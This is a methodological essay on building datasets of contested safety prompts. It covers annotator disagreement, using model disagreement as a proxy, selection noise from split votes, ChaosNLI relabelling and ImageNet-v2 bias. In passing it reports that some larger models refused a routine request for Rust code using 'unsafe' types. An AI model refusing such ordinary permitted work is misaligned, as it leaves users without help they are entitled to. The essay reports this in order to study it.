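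People's scores for a polite greeting may differ because they use the scale differently or because they compared the greeting with the other replies on the screen (each opening prompt drew up to four), but probably not because they hold opposing values. Careless use of the slider doesn't seem to explain most of the variation either, since when one person received the same reply twice, the two scores differed by only 5.8 points on average. However, that comparison makes people look more consistent because the identical replies usually appeared together.

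PluriHarms also used a scale of about 100 points, so part of its variance may come from people who rate everything high or low. A builder can remove the effect of these habits by comparing each rating with that person's average. But Kirk and colleagues warn that this can also remove real differences, since a person who consistently gives low scores may belong to a community that the models serve badly. They couldn't separate the two explanations in their data.

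Some direct evidence links subject to disagreement. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), Arabic speakers rated responses for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. The paper examined the 50 prompt–response pairs with the most disagreement, each of which had received both a 1 and a 5. Fourteen concerned politics, geopolitics or sect, ten concerned religion, and nine concerned family. These counts support choosing prompts by subject only if the categories make up a larger share of the 50 than of the whole dataset. One response to "Does God create evil?" received ratings of 1, 5 and 5, so a single annotator's mistake could have put it among the most disputed.

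### Many annotators and no target

DICES shows how much disagreement can appear in conversations that were not chosen for it. Aroyo and colleagues balanced a sample of 350 conversations by existing safety labels and chose a larger set of 990 to cover three levels of provocation. Experts considered only about a fifth of the 350 debatable. They considered more than 40% benign and divided the rest about evenly between moderate and extreme harm.

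Annotators still disagreed often, and their majority verdict differed from the expert's label on 34% of the conversations, usually because the expert called a conversation unsafe and the majority did not. The team's method of combining answers may have added to the disagreement. Each annotator answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" made that annotator's overall verdict unsafe. A long list of questions gives a careless annotator more chances to produce a dissenting verdict. Combining the answers also hides disagreement between two people who call a conversation unsafe for different reasons.

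DICES is a poor baseline for everyday chatbot use because every conversation came from someone trying to provoke the chatbot. It does show that adversarial conversations can divide annotators even when nobody selected them for split votes or middling harm. With 104 usable judgements per conversation, a builder can identify the contested conversations afterwards and compare them with those in the same sample that annotators agreed on. This method requires a lot of annotation. The 123 original annotators completed 43,050 questionnaires for 350 conversations, while PluriHarms needed 15,000 single ratings for its 150 prompts.

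### Trading noisy votes for a model's judgement

Selecting prompts before anyone rates them avoids relying on a handful of old votes, so no annotator's wrong click could have put a prompt into PluriHarms. The 100 ratings per prompt collected later still contain errors, but they are a fair test of whether the prompts are borderline because they played no part in the selection. A builder who then kept only the prompts with the highest variance would be selecting by votes again, though with 100 votes per prompt instead of five.

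The drawback is that the dataset depends on a model's judgment of what is borderline. If DeepSeek treats a kind of request as clearly harmful but half the public sees nothing wrong with it, DeepSeek will place it near level 1.0, where the algorithm selects almost nothing, and annotators will probably never see it. The team can use ratings of the final 150 prompts to find any that the model wrongly considered borderline, but to find contested prompts that were left out, they would have to collect ratings for prompts from the rest of the pool.

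People who choose the subjects of prompts also bring their own assumptions. The CoVal prompts reflect what one company's researchers considered subjective. In PRISM, many participants chose the subjects, and those from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. A subject that is controversial in one country may hardly come up in another.

A model can also easily make a request borderline through wording, by leaving out its purpose or adding "hypothetically", as DeepSeek did with the gun at level 0.4. If annotators then disagree, they may be guessing at different purposes, as with the grandmother's bank account. A dataset full of such prompts would measure how people fill in missing details more than how their values differ.

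Li and colleagues asked for prompts that a real user might type, but also required every prompt to be grammatical and coherent, which many real messages are not. Some of CoVal's synthetic prompts instead imitate hasty typing, with no capitals or punctuation. It is hard to check whether either kind seems real. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), three people ranked prompts by how real they seemed, and their agreement was only 0.21 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, even though the guidelines suggested what to look for. One of them noticed that some prompts were built from templates and decided that this didn't make them less real. Model annotators reached 0.65, so a builder who used models to check realism would get more consistent answers than people give, but wouldn't know whether those answers were right.

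## Can disagreement among models stand in for disagreement among people?

To avoid relying on one model's idea of a borderline prompt, a builder can run several models over a large unlabelled pool and send annotators the items on which the models disagree. Models label items far more cheaply than people do, so the builder can search a pool of millions. *AICompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with AI companions, is a simple example. It selected 1,595 conversations for manual review because four models had labelled them unsafe, which it treated as a sign of uncertainty. One annotator labelled each conversation and later revised the labels with the models' answers in view, so the benchmark can't show whether people would have disagreed too.

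The method resembles query by committee, which Seung and colleagues described in 1992 as a way to choose training data. A developer trains several models on the same few labelled items, finds the unlabelled items on which the models disagree most, and asks a person to label those. Each label proves some of the models wrong, so the developer learns more from it than from a label that all the models predicted. The developer assumes that the person knows the right answer, whereas someone choosing contested test prompts wants ones that a single person's answer doesn't settle.

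### Nine classifiers and three bands of comments

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* applies the idea in its VOICED dataset. The researchers ran nine offensive-speech classifiers on political comments from YouTube news videos, a million each from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They then grouped the comments into three bands, those flagged by 0–1, 4–5 or 8–9 classifiers, and left out the rest.

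The middle band held 10.1% of the pool and the lowest band about two-thirds. The team drew equally from all three bands, which raised the middle band's share to a third. They also balanced the sample across networks and time periods. This gave 1,110 comments, to which they added 600 containing "gun" and 600 containing "abortion". About 20 annotators rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents.

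Twenty votes per comment are enough to test whether people disagreed more in the middle band, but the paper doesn't report human disagreement by band. The votes are public, so someone else could check. The researchers do report how well the majority labels of different groups matched, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of inter-rater reliability for two sets of labels:

| Majority labels compared | General comments | "Abortion" comments | "Gun" comments |
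|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and Republicans | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Classifiers and Democrats | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Classifiers and Independents | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

On general comments, each political group agreed more with the other groups than with the classifiers. The classifiers are therefore a poor guide to what people find offensive, but they could still be good at identifying which comments are hard to judge.

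Political conflict could explain why Democrats and Republicans agreed no better than chance on gun comments, but it less easily explains why both groups also failed to agree with Independents. Careless annotation or labels that fell mostly into one category could produce the same scores.

Some of the disagreement among the classifiers comes from their training data rather than the comments. Eight of the nine were the same language model, each trained on a different collection of posts, and the share of posts labelled offensive in those collections ranged from 9% to 83%. A classifier trained mostly on offensive posts will probably flag more comments, so a five-to-four split can reflect differences between these old datasets.

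The classifiers also all missed some of the same kinds of offence. The researchers found that the classifiers often relied on profanity, while people paid more attention to whom a comment was about. All three political groups found a dismissive remark about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender Olympic champion, offensive, but the classifiers did not. A search for comments on which classifiers disagree would have missed a remark like that even if people had been divided over it.

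### A direct comparison on tweets

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) compared disagreement among models with disagreement among people, tweet by tweet. The researchers ran five classifiers over 400,000 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. The classifiers were unanimous on about 92% of the tweets, split 4–1 on 5% and 3–2 on 3%. The researchers took similar numbers of tweets from each level of agreement, half with a classifier majority for "offensive" and half with a majority against, and had five people label each tweet. They used test tweets with known answers to remove careless annotators.

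These are the results for the 10,753 tweets that kept five human labels:

| Classifiers voting "offensive" | Tweets | People unanimous | People split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 1,925 | 75% | 8% |
| 1 of 5 | 1,680 | 44% | 27% |
| 2 of 5 | 1,689 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 of 5 | 1,682 | 34% | 35% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,680 | 29% | 36% |
| 5 of 5 | 2,097 | 33% | 33% |

People disagreed far more often on tweets that divided the five classifiers than on tweets that none flagged, but they disagreed just as often on tweets that all five flagged as offensive. Human disagreement tracked whether any classifier had flagged the tweet, so choosing only the 3–2 splits would have yielded almost no more human disagreement than choosing the tweets that all five flagged.

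Leonardelli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.51 between agreement among classifiers and agreement among annotators. Their counts give this figure if each set of five votes is placed on a six-step scale from unanimously inoffensive to unanimously offensive. That scale reflects both which label the voters chose and how much they agreed. If the scale records only how much they agreed (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2), the same counts give a correlation of about 0.16.

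The tweets that split the classifiers 3–2 also accounted for only a small share of the tweets that divided people. If no classifier flagged any of the 92% of tweets on which the classifiers were unanimous, people would split 3–2 on about 8% of those tweets, or 7.5% of the pool. The tweets that split the classifiers 3–2 would add only about 1%, so a search limited to them would find roughly a tenth of the tweets that divide people 3–2. Chance may account for many of the splits it would miss, because five annotators will split 3–2 about 8% of the time on a tweet to which one person in ten objects.

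### Newer models and unclear instructions

All five of those classifiers were versions of one small language model, trained on nearly the same data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested a more varied set of 13 models, most of them much stronger, on 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerns fiscal policy. Three doctoral students labelled 100 texts per task, following the same instructions as the models.

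The team measured disagreement among the models as twice the variance of their yes-or-no answers. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed most, this measure averaged 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.25 for texts on which they split. The figures were similar for the other seven tasks.

A builder needs to know the reverse, whether people split on texts that split the models. For each task, Nakamura and colleagues gave paid online workers the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. By the same measure, the workers' disagreement was 14 percentage points higher on the second set. It was 10 points higher on texts that had split the students than on texts that had not. The models' votes predicted the workers' disagreement at least as well as the students' votes did. However, the comparison favours the models, because the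 team chose texts from the two ends of the models' range.

These results are the best evidence for the method, but the tasks did not concern safety, and much of the shared disagreement may have come from the instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, the students' reliability rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed better with the students. People and models were given the same instructions, so gaps in them will cause disagreement in both groups. This doesn't show that models will also disagree about the comedy routine about saying grace, where annotators understand the task but differ in their values.

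Models can also split on items that people with the right knowledge agree about. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a project in which two education experts sorted tutors' remarks into 30 categories. When three language models labelled 825 of these remarks, the more the models disagreed, the less often their majority answer matched the experts' label. The experts had discussed each remark until they agreed, so the models were disagreeing about remarks that were difficult but that the experts could settle. The same could happen with safety prompts about finance, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models are generally poor at spotting problems in advice on finance and other regulated subjects.

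### Asking a model how people would vote

A builder can also ask one model to predict what share of annotators would call an item harmful. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested this with models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The researchers calculated the variance implied by each predicted share and compared it with the variance of the annotators' votes.

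On randomly chosen posts from a hate-speech collection, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.46, so the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's disagreement. On preferences between chatbot answers, the best correlation was 0.23. The study dates from 2025, and stronger models may do better, but larger size alone did not reliably help. It improved predictions of the majority's answer more than predictions of disagreement.

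Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than ordinary chat models on the most divisive items. The researchers read 40 cases where the two kinds of model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model had assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model had considered people's different backgrounds. Chat models improved when the researchers asked them to reason before answering, so step-by-step reasoning wasn't itself the problem.

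Small models the researchers trained on human votes often did better, with a correlation of 0.55 on hate speech. But their correlation was close to zero on preferences between chatbot answers. Training them also requires thousands of items with several human labels each, which a builder with an unlabelled pool doesn't have.

A substitute that needs only one model is to ask it the same question many times and measure how much its answers vary. In 95% of the comparisons, this predicted human variance less well than directly asking the model what share of annotators would give a particular answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise found that the spread of a single model's scores correlated weakly or not at all with human disagreement.

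### Models that behave differently

In all of these studies, the models judged items. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) instead compared how models answer difficult requests, looking for gaps and contradictions in specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The models also wrote two versions of each request in which the user already favours one of the values. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

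Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. For each of the two values in a scenario, the team placed the answers on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and took the standard deviation across models. The larger of the two was the scenario's disagreement score, and 1.5 or more counted as high. For example, if six models score 3 and the other six score 6, the standard deviation is 1.5.

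Three judge models then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In a random sample of scenarios, all five models failed the check 1.1% of the time. Where the five disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%, or 4.6 times as high. It was 9.7% in the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% in those with the least, a ratio of more than 13. The paper therefore reports that strong disagreement goes with 5 to 13 times the rate of "frequent" violations, meaning scenarios in which every model fails.

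This is good evidence that disagreement among models helps find weak points in a specification. It is less clear-cut, though, because the check counted answers that the judges called ambiguous as failures, and the judges' inter-rater reliability was only 0.42.

Disagreement among models is much weaker evidence about people, because Zhang and colleagues collected no human ratings and because models can behave differently where people would agree. One user asked for Rust code using "unsafe" types, a routine feature of that programming language. Some of the larger models refused while smaller ones complied, much as a tired annotator might object to the word "kill" in a question about a Python process. Another user asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but their disagreement score was still high because some suggested safer alternatives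 and others just refused.

Models can also behave alike where people are divided. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers considered this a breach of the Model Spec, under which models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Many people would defend the refusal and many would object to it, but comparing the models' answers would not reveal that disagreement.

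### Hard and Regular images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, used models both to invent items and to vote on their labels. One model reads a safety policy and proposes a borderline scene, and an image generator draws it. One picture shows a shopping-mall display that sells live puppies from transparent compartments, like a vending machine. The classifier that the team wants to improve and three model annotators then label the image.

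An image enters the Hard pool if the three model annotators split, or if they agree with one another but not with the classifier. After a split, each annotator reads the others' arguments and votes again. If they still disagree, a jury of three calls to a stronger model decides by majority. The team sampled the Regular pool without regard to disagreement.

Of 392 proposed images, 45 qualified as Hard, 7 because the classifier disagreed with all the model annotators and 38 because the model annotators disagreed with each other. After debate, the annotators agreed unanimously on 27 of those 38, and the jury decided the other 11. Debate saves money if the aim is to give each image a label. It would be a poor way to decide whether an image is contested, since two people can hear each other's reasons and still disagree. The system does keep the votes from before the debate, which record the original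 splits.

The team gave the classifier a few labelled images from one of the pools as examples and counted how many unsafe images it missed in a public test set. The set consisted of images that an older model had misjudged:

| What the classifier received | Share of unsafe images missed |
|---|---|
| No policy or examples | 87.5% |
| Policy only | 41.3% |
| Policy and 4 examples from 350 Regular images | 29.7% |
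| Policy and 4 examples from 50 Hard images | 24.5% |

Hard examples helped more than Regular ones here, although their confidence intervals overlap slightly. When an older family of models generated and selected the examples, the Hard ones reduced the miss rate by less than one percentage point compared with the policy alone.

These results show that the selected images can be useful to a classifier, but not whether people disagree about them more often. To test that, two trained experts labelled 100 images that the team had chosen with the help of model disagreement and 100 that it had not, without knowing which were which. They disagreed on 24 of the chosen images and 17 of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 18 percentage points, so the selection may have had no effect on human disagreement. One likely reason is that the three model annotators were separate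 calls to the same model, and disagreement among such calls has predicted human disagreement poorly elsewhere.

### What the models miss together

Using different models should help, but they may have more in common than their makers' names suggest. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers and checked whether they made mistakes on the same pairs. If n models have an average error correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

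n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an error correlation of 0.60. Three such models are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4 independent ones.

A builder who selects prompts on which models split will miss more contested prompts when the models' votes are correlated. Suppose three models are each equally likely to call a contested prompt safe or unsafe. If they vote independently, they will split on 75% of these prompts. If their votes have a correlation of 0.60, they will split on only 30%, and the builder will mistake the other 70% for consensus items.

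Choosing models from different companies only partly solves the problem. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* found that labels varied much more when the models came from different companies than when they all came from one, and that telling a model to imitate a particular expert added little. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests on general chatbot answers, the errors of leading models were about as strongly correlated across companies (0.42) as among three of Google's models (0.40). Models can give more varied answers overall and still go wrong on the same items. The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

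Combining strong and weak models gives more independent votes. When Hossain's team added five small open models to six leading ones, the votes on the safety pairs went from being equivalent to about 2 independent votes to 3.1. But a weak model may disagree with the others because it has misread the item or the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. Following that advice reduces the number of splits caused by such errors, but the remaining models are more likely to miss the same things.

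Model annotators disagree about safety. Every pair of models that Oesterling and colleagues compared gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the items in BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers. But they cite earlier findings that models disagree less than people do on such tasks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that replacing people with models on contested subjects such as hate speech can hide the range of human views.

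I think the evidence supports using models to thin out a pool in which most items are plainly harmless. It also supports using disagreement among models to find unclear instructions, provided that the models can do the task and read the same instructions as the annotators. It doesn't support treating a unanimous verdict of "unsafe" as a sign that people agree, or relying on models to find disputes over values when their training has taught them all the same answer. A builder can detect the disagreements that models miss only by sending annotators some of the items on which the models agree. Leonardelli's team did this and found that people split 3–2 on a third of the tweets that all five classifiers had flagged.

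## Why does picking split votes also pick up noise?

Annotators make mistakes, and if most items in a pool are consensus items, most of the mistakes will be on those. A few consensus items will get two or three mistaken votes each, so selecting for split votes will pick them up along with the contested items. The number of consensus items selected this way depends on how often annotators make mistakes, how many of them vote on each item, and how rare contested items are.

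### A pool of 10,000 prompts

Suppose a pool holds 9,000 prompts that every careful annotator would call safe and 1,000 on which careful annotators would split evenly. Five annotators vote on each prompt, and a builder selects every prompt with two or three "unsafe" votes. 5% of the votes are slips, meaning the annotator gives the opposite of the label they would have chosen on a careful reading.

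A consensus prompt gets two "unsafe" votes when exactly two of its five annotators slip. There are 10 ways to pick the two, so the chance is

10 × 0.05² × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0214.

The chance of exactly three slips is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.0011.

Together that is about 2.26%, or 203 of the 9,000 consensus prompts.

Each vote on a contested prompt is like the toss of a fair coin. Five votes have 32 equally likely outcomes, of which 10 contain two "unsafe" votes and 10 contain three. The rule therefore selects 20/32 of the contested prompts, or 625. Slips don't change that number, because they turn "safe" into "unsafe" as often as the reverse.

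The builder gets 828 prompts, and 203 of them, or 25%, are consensus prompts that got in through noise. If the slip rate is 10% instead of 5%, the chances of exactly two and exactly three slips on a consensus prompt rise to 0.0729 and 0.0081. The rule then selects 729 consensus prompts, which make up 54% of the dataset. Doubling the slip rate multiplies their number by 3.6 because at least two people have to slip on the same prompt. At either slip rate, the rule also misses 375 contested prompts whose votes happened to fall 4–1 or 5–0.

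The rarer contested prompts are, the worse the mixture gets. This table gives the share of selected prompts that are really consensus prompts, still with five votes each:

| Contested prompts in the pool | 2% slips | 5% slips | 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 5% | 25% | 54% |
| 30% | 1% | 8% | 23% |

The same annotators, taking the same care, can therefore produce a fairly clean selection from one pool and a nearly useless one from another. This is a problem for the argument that targeting saves money, because it saves the most when contested items are rare, which is also when a selection based on few votes contains the most noise.

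More votes per prompt help a great deal. Here the pool again has 10% contested prompts, and the builder takes the most even splits available:

| Votes per prompt | Splits selected | Consensus prompts selected (5% slips) | Contested prompts selected | Noise share, 5% slips | Noise share, 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2–1 | 1,283 | 750 | 63% | 76% |
| 5 | 3–2 | 203 | 625 | 25% | 54% |
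| 10 | 6–4 or 5–5 | 9 | 656 | 1% | 15% |

With three votes, a single slip is enough to split the panel, while with ten, at least four people have to slip on the same prompt. A looser rule also lets in more noise. If the builder with five votes and a 5% slip rate also accepts 4–1 splits, one slip is enough, and the noise share rises from 25% to 68%.

### Where the simple pool flatters the builder

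The calculation assumes that annotators are equally likely to slip on every consensus prompt. In practice, slips tend to cluster, because annotators slip more often on a question about killing a Python process than on one about the weather. If they slip at a rate of 10% on half the consensus prompts and never on the other half, the average is still 5%, but the rule selects about 365 consensus prompts instead of 203. An estimate of the noise in a selection may therefore be too low if it relies on the average slip rate on easy test items.

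Real pools also contain prompts between the two extremes. If a share p of annotators would vote "unsafe", the chance of a 3–2 or 2–3 split is

10p²(1−p)²,

which is ten times the square of the variance p(1−p). A prompt to which one careful person in ten sincerely objects therefore has the same 8.1% chance of selection as a consensus prompt with a slip rate of 10%, and the two will produce the same patterns of votes however many people vote. To tell them apart, a builder needs other evidence, such as the annotators' reasons or their answers on a second reading.

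### Regression to the mean

Items selected because annotators split on them look more divided in the original votes than they will in new ones. Each split depends partly on the item and partly on chance, including who voted and who made mistakes. A rule that picks the most even splits favours items that chance pushed toward an even split, and that chance effect doesn't carry over to new annotators. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

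In the worked pool with 5% slips, every selected prompt has a 3–2 vote. Five people form ten pairs, and six of those pairs disagree on a 3–2 vote, so the disagreement rate estimated from these votes is 60%. Two new annotators would disagree 50% of the time on the contested prompts and 9.5% of the time on the consensus prompts, which averages 40% over the 828 selected prompts, compared with 14% over the whole pool. The selected prompts are much more divisive than average, but less divisive than the estimate from the original votes. If five new people voted on each selected prompt, only 48% of the prompts would split 3–2 again.

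Part of the fall comes from the selection rule rather than from mistakes. Disagreement on the contested prompts drops from 60% to 50%, even though their annotators are sincerely and evenly divided, because the rule accepts only 3–2 votes and discards cases where the same kind of prompt drew a 4–1 or 5–0 vote.

A builder can't detect the effect in the old votes, because they all look like 3–2 splits. Detecting it requires new votes, so a second round of voting is the natural remedy.

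### A hundred new labels for each split item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) ran this test on a large scale in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. In a language-inference task, annotators read a context and a statement and decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI, have five labels for each item in their development sets, one from the person who wrote the statement and four from other people. The researchers took the items whose majority label had exactly three of the five votes, 1,514 in SNLI and 1,599 in MNLI, and collected 100 new labels for each item. The result is called ChaosNLI.

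The rule excluded items whose original votes split 2–2–1, because they had no majority label, so ChaosNLI lacks some of the items that looked most divided. ChaosNLI also includes 1,532 items from a third collection, which the team relabelled in full instead of selecting for disagreement.

The team was looking for items on which good annotators disagree, so it couldn't use agreement to check their work. Instead, it built a set of clear items by collecting 50 labels for each candidate and keeping those on which more than 95% of people gave the same answer. Newcomers had to get five of these right before starting, and about 40% failed. Those who passed labelled another 10 to 12 with feedback and could not continue if they scored below 75%. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden test. The team blocked anyone whose accuracy on the hidden tests fell below 75% or who missed four in a row.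 The training and the hidden tests together removed another 14%.

Even then, the remaining annotators averaged about 92% on the clear items. Some of the other 8% may have been sincere minority readings, since up to 5% of people had dissented when the team chose the items. But the figure suggests the slip rates in the worked pool are realistic. At an 8% slip rate, the noise share there would be 44%.

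The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Four examples Nie and colleagues give show how differently two items could turn out after the same kind of split:

| Context | Statement | Five old labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 correct, 2 neither | 7 correct, 93 neither |
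| A person glides through the air under a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 correct, 2 neither | 50 correct, 50 neither |
| A man sees Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols | He has spotted Adrin preparing to fire | 2 correct, 3 neither | 94 correct, 5 neither, 1 incorrect |
| Men at a bar sit near a blonde woman with a fabulous figure | The men didn't appreciate her figure | 3 incorrect, 2 neither | 56 incorrect, 44 neither |

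The parachute and the men at the bar are contested items, and the five old votes were a fair guide to them. The headphones and the pistols are near-consensus items, but in both cases the old majority chose the label that almost nobody chose later. A builder who looked only at the five votes would have had no reason to treat the headphones and the parachute differently.

*More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) gives another such pair from the SNLI items. Both items entered the dataset with three out of five votes for one label. For a woman in a red hat and black coat, 87 of 100 people later said that the context leaves open whether she is asleep, and 13 said that she definitely isn't. For a woman holding a child, 53 said that it leaves open whether she is asleep at home, and 46 said that she definitely isn't.

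### What a changed majority means

In the worked pool, new votes would change the majority on roughly 320 of the selected prompts, and about 310 of those would be contested. A contested prompt changes its majority about half the time because it has no stable majority. When a consensus prompt splits 3–2, it is nearly always because two people slipped, so the majority was right and new votes will confirm it. With a 5% slip rate, this is true of 193 of the 203 consensus prompts selected. The 25% and 32% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of split items that were noise, which would get the worked pool almost backwards.

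Changed majorities therefore show that a label settled by three votes to two is unstable. How evenly the 100 new labels split is better evidence of whether the disagreement itself was real. The SNLI items had an average entropy of 0.80 bits, equivalent to a two-way split of 76–24. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which the original five annotators had all agreed. Those items averaged 0.31 bits, equivalent to a split of about 94–6.

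Both figures moved toward the middle. Every selected item started with an entropy of at least 0.97 bits, since a 3–2 split has 0.97 and a 3–1–1 split has 1.37. The SNLI items fell to 0.80, while the unanimous items rose from 0 to 0.31. The gap between the two groups shrank but stayed large, so the old splits carried information about which items divide people.

The MNLI items averaged 1.07 bits, more than the entropy of a 3–2 split. This is possible because there are three labels, and a hundred people are more likely than five to use all of them. In this collection, most of the disagreement suggested by five votes remained with a hundred votes.

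### The same five-vote pattern with different amounts of noise

*Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026) mainly shows that a pattern reported inside ChaosNLI doesn't hold in the full collections, but it also counts how often annotators disagreed. Of 9,986 SNLI items with five labels, 55% were unanimous, 28% had a single dissenter and 17% were more evenly split. The worked pool with 10% slips has similar proportions, at 54%, 33% and 14%. In that pool, more than half of the even splits are noise.

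The new labels suggest a smaller share in SNLI. If screened annotators mislabel about 8% of clear items, a consensus item should have an entropy of 0.4 to 0.5 bits, depending on whether the mistakes go to one wrong label or two. According to Choi, three-quarters of the split SNLI items were above 0.58 bits, and three-quarters of the split MNLI items were above 0.92, which is about the entropy of a 66–34 split. By this rough standard, up to a quarter of the split SNLI items could be consensus items, and far fewer of the MNLI items. The counts of five-vote splits didn't show this, so a builder can't work out the noise in a selection from how many items split.

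Chance and carelessness don't explain every change, either. In MNLI, the number of items with a majority for "definitely correct" rose from 513 to 741, while the number for "neither" fell from 721 to 583. SNLI changed in the opposite direction, with more items for "neither" and fewer for "definitely correct". Random slips would not obviously move the two collections in opposite directions. The new annotators may have drawn the line between "definitely correct" and "neither" in a different place. The headphones example looks like a case of this, since people who wear headphones usually listen to something but not always to music. Nie and colleagues suggest that the shift in MNLI may be related to its mix of genres, but they leave the cause open.

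This kind of change is hard to class as noise. If the first annotators took "correct" to mean "very likely" and the later ones took it to mean "certain", both groups labelled carefully but understood the task differently. A safety dataset would have the same problem if its second group of annotators received a revised policy.

### How well a hundred votes repeat

To check their results, Nie and colleagues drew 200 items from each collection and had 100 new people label each one. The two groups chose the same majority label on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. Their label distributions were also close, with an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.06 in SNLI and 0.07 in MNLI. Most of the disagreement in ChaosNLI is therefore a stable property of the items and of the kind of people who labelled them, rather than a result of chance in who was asked.

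The same second group agreed with the old five-vote majority on only 77.5% of the SNLI items and 66% of the MNLI items. These results suggest that many items that split five people also divide a hundred, and that the hundred would often choose a different label for such an item than the five did.

Estimates of disagreement become more accurate only slowly between five votes and a hundred. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew small random samples from ChaosNLI's 100 labels and compared each sample's entropy with that of the full set. The correlation was 0.44 with 3 labels, 0.74 with 10 and 0.85 with 20. Squaring these correlations shows that 3 labels account for about a fifth of the variation in entropy between items, 10 for a little over half and 20 for nearly three-quarters. All the items had already split annotators once,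 so they were more alike than items in an ordinary pool and harder to rank. A builder picking the most divisive items from a set of fairly divisive ones faces the same difficulty.

Gruber and colleagues came to a similar view using a statistical model that estimates how often annotators confuse one label with another. The estimates were reasonably stable when a few items had many labels each, but failed when many items had few labels each. The model assumes that every item has one true label, so it is better suited to studying confusion between labels than differences in annotators' values.

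### Models and unstable labels

Models also tend to score lower on items that people disagree about. Nie and colleagues tested language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and sorted the items by the entropy of their new labels. Accuracy against the new majority label fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, where the models did little better than guessing and sometimes worse. The researchers questioned whether it was worth comparing models on that last group.

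Unstable labels account for part of the drop, but they could also make a model seem as good as people when it is far behind. On the split MNLI items, the larger version of RoBERTa matched the old majority 67% of the time, slightly more often than the second group of 100 people did on their sample. Against the new majority, the model scored 64% and the people scored 86%.

Newer models still differ from people on these items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 of the MNLI items to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models disagreed with the majority of 100 people on 28% to 36% of the items. Two groups of 100 people differed on only 14%, so unstable labels can't fully explain the models' disagreement with people.

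### The same bias in a set of photographs

Selection on a few noisy votes has also misled researchers who wanted items on which people agree. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, long used to test image classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, to see whether classifiers had become too closely fitted to the old one. They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and had about ten annotators per photograph judge whether it showed the named object. The share who said yes is called the selection frequency. For each kind of object, they picked candidates so that the selection frequencies matched those of ImageNet. Classifiers nevertheless scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

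*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of that drop to the matching. Suppose a photograph from each source has a measured selection frequency of 75%. ImageNet's makers had already kept only photographs that most annotators accepted, so the ImageNet photograph's true frequency is probably 75% or higher. Most of the unfiltered Flickr candidates have low frequencies, so the Flickr photograph's true frequency is more likely below 75%, and it measured higher because of which annotators happened to see it. Matching on measured frequency therefore tends to pair an ImageNet photograph with a Flickr photograph whose true frequency is lower.

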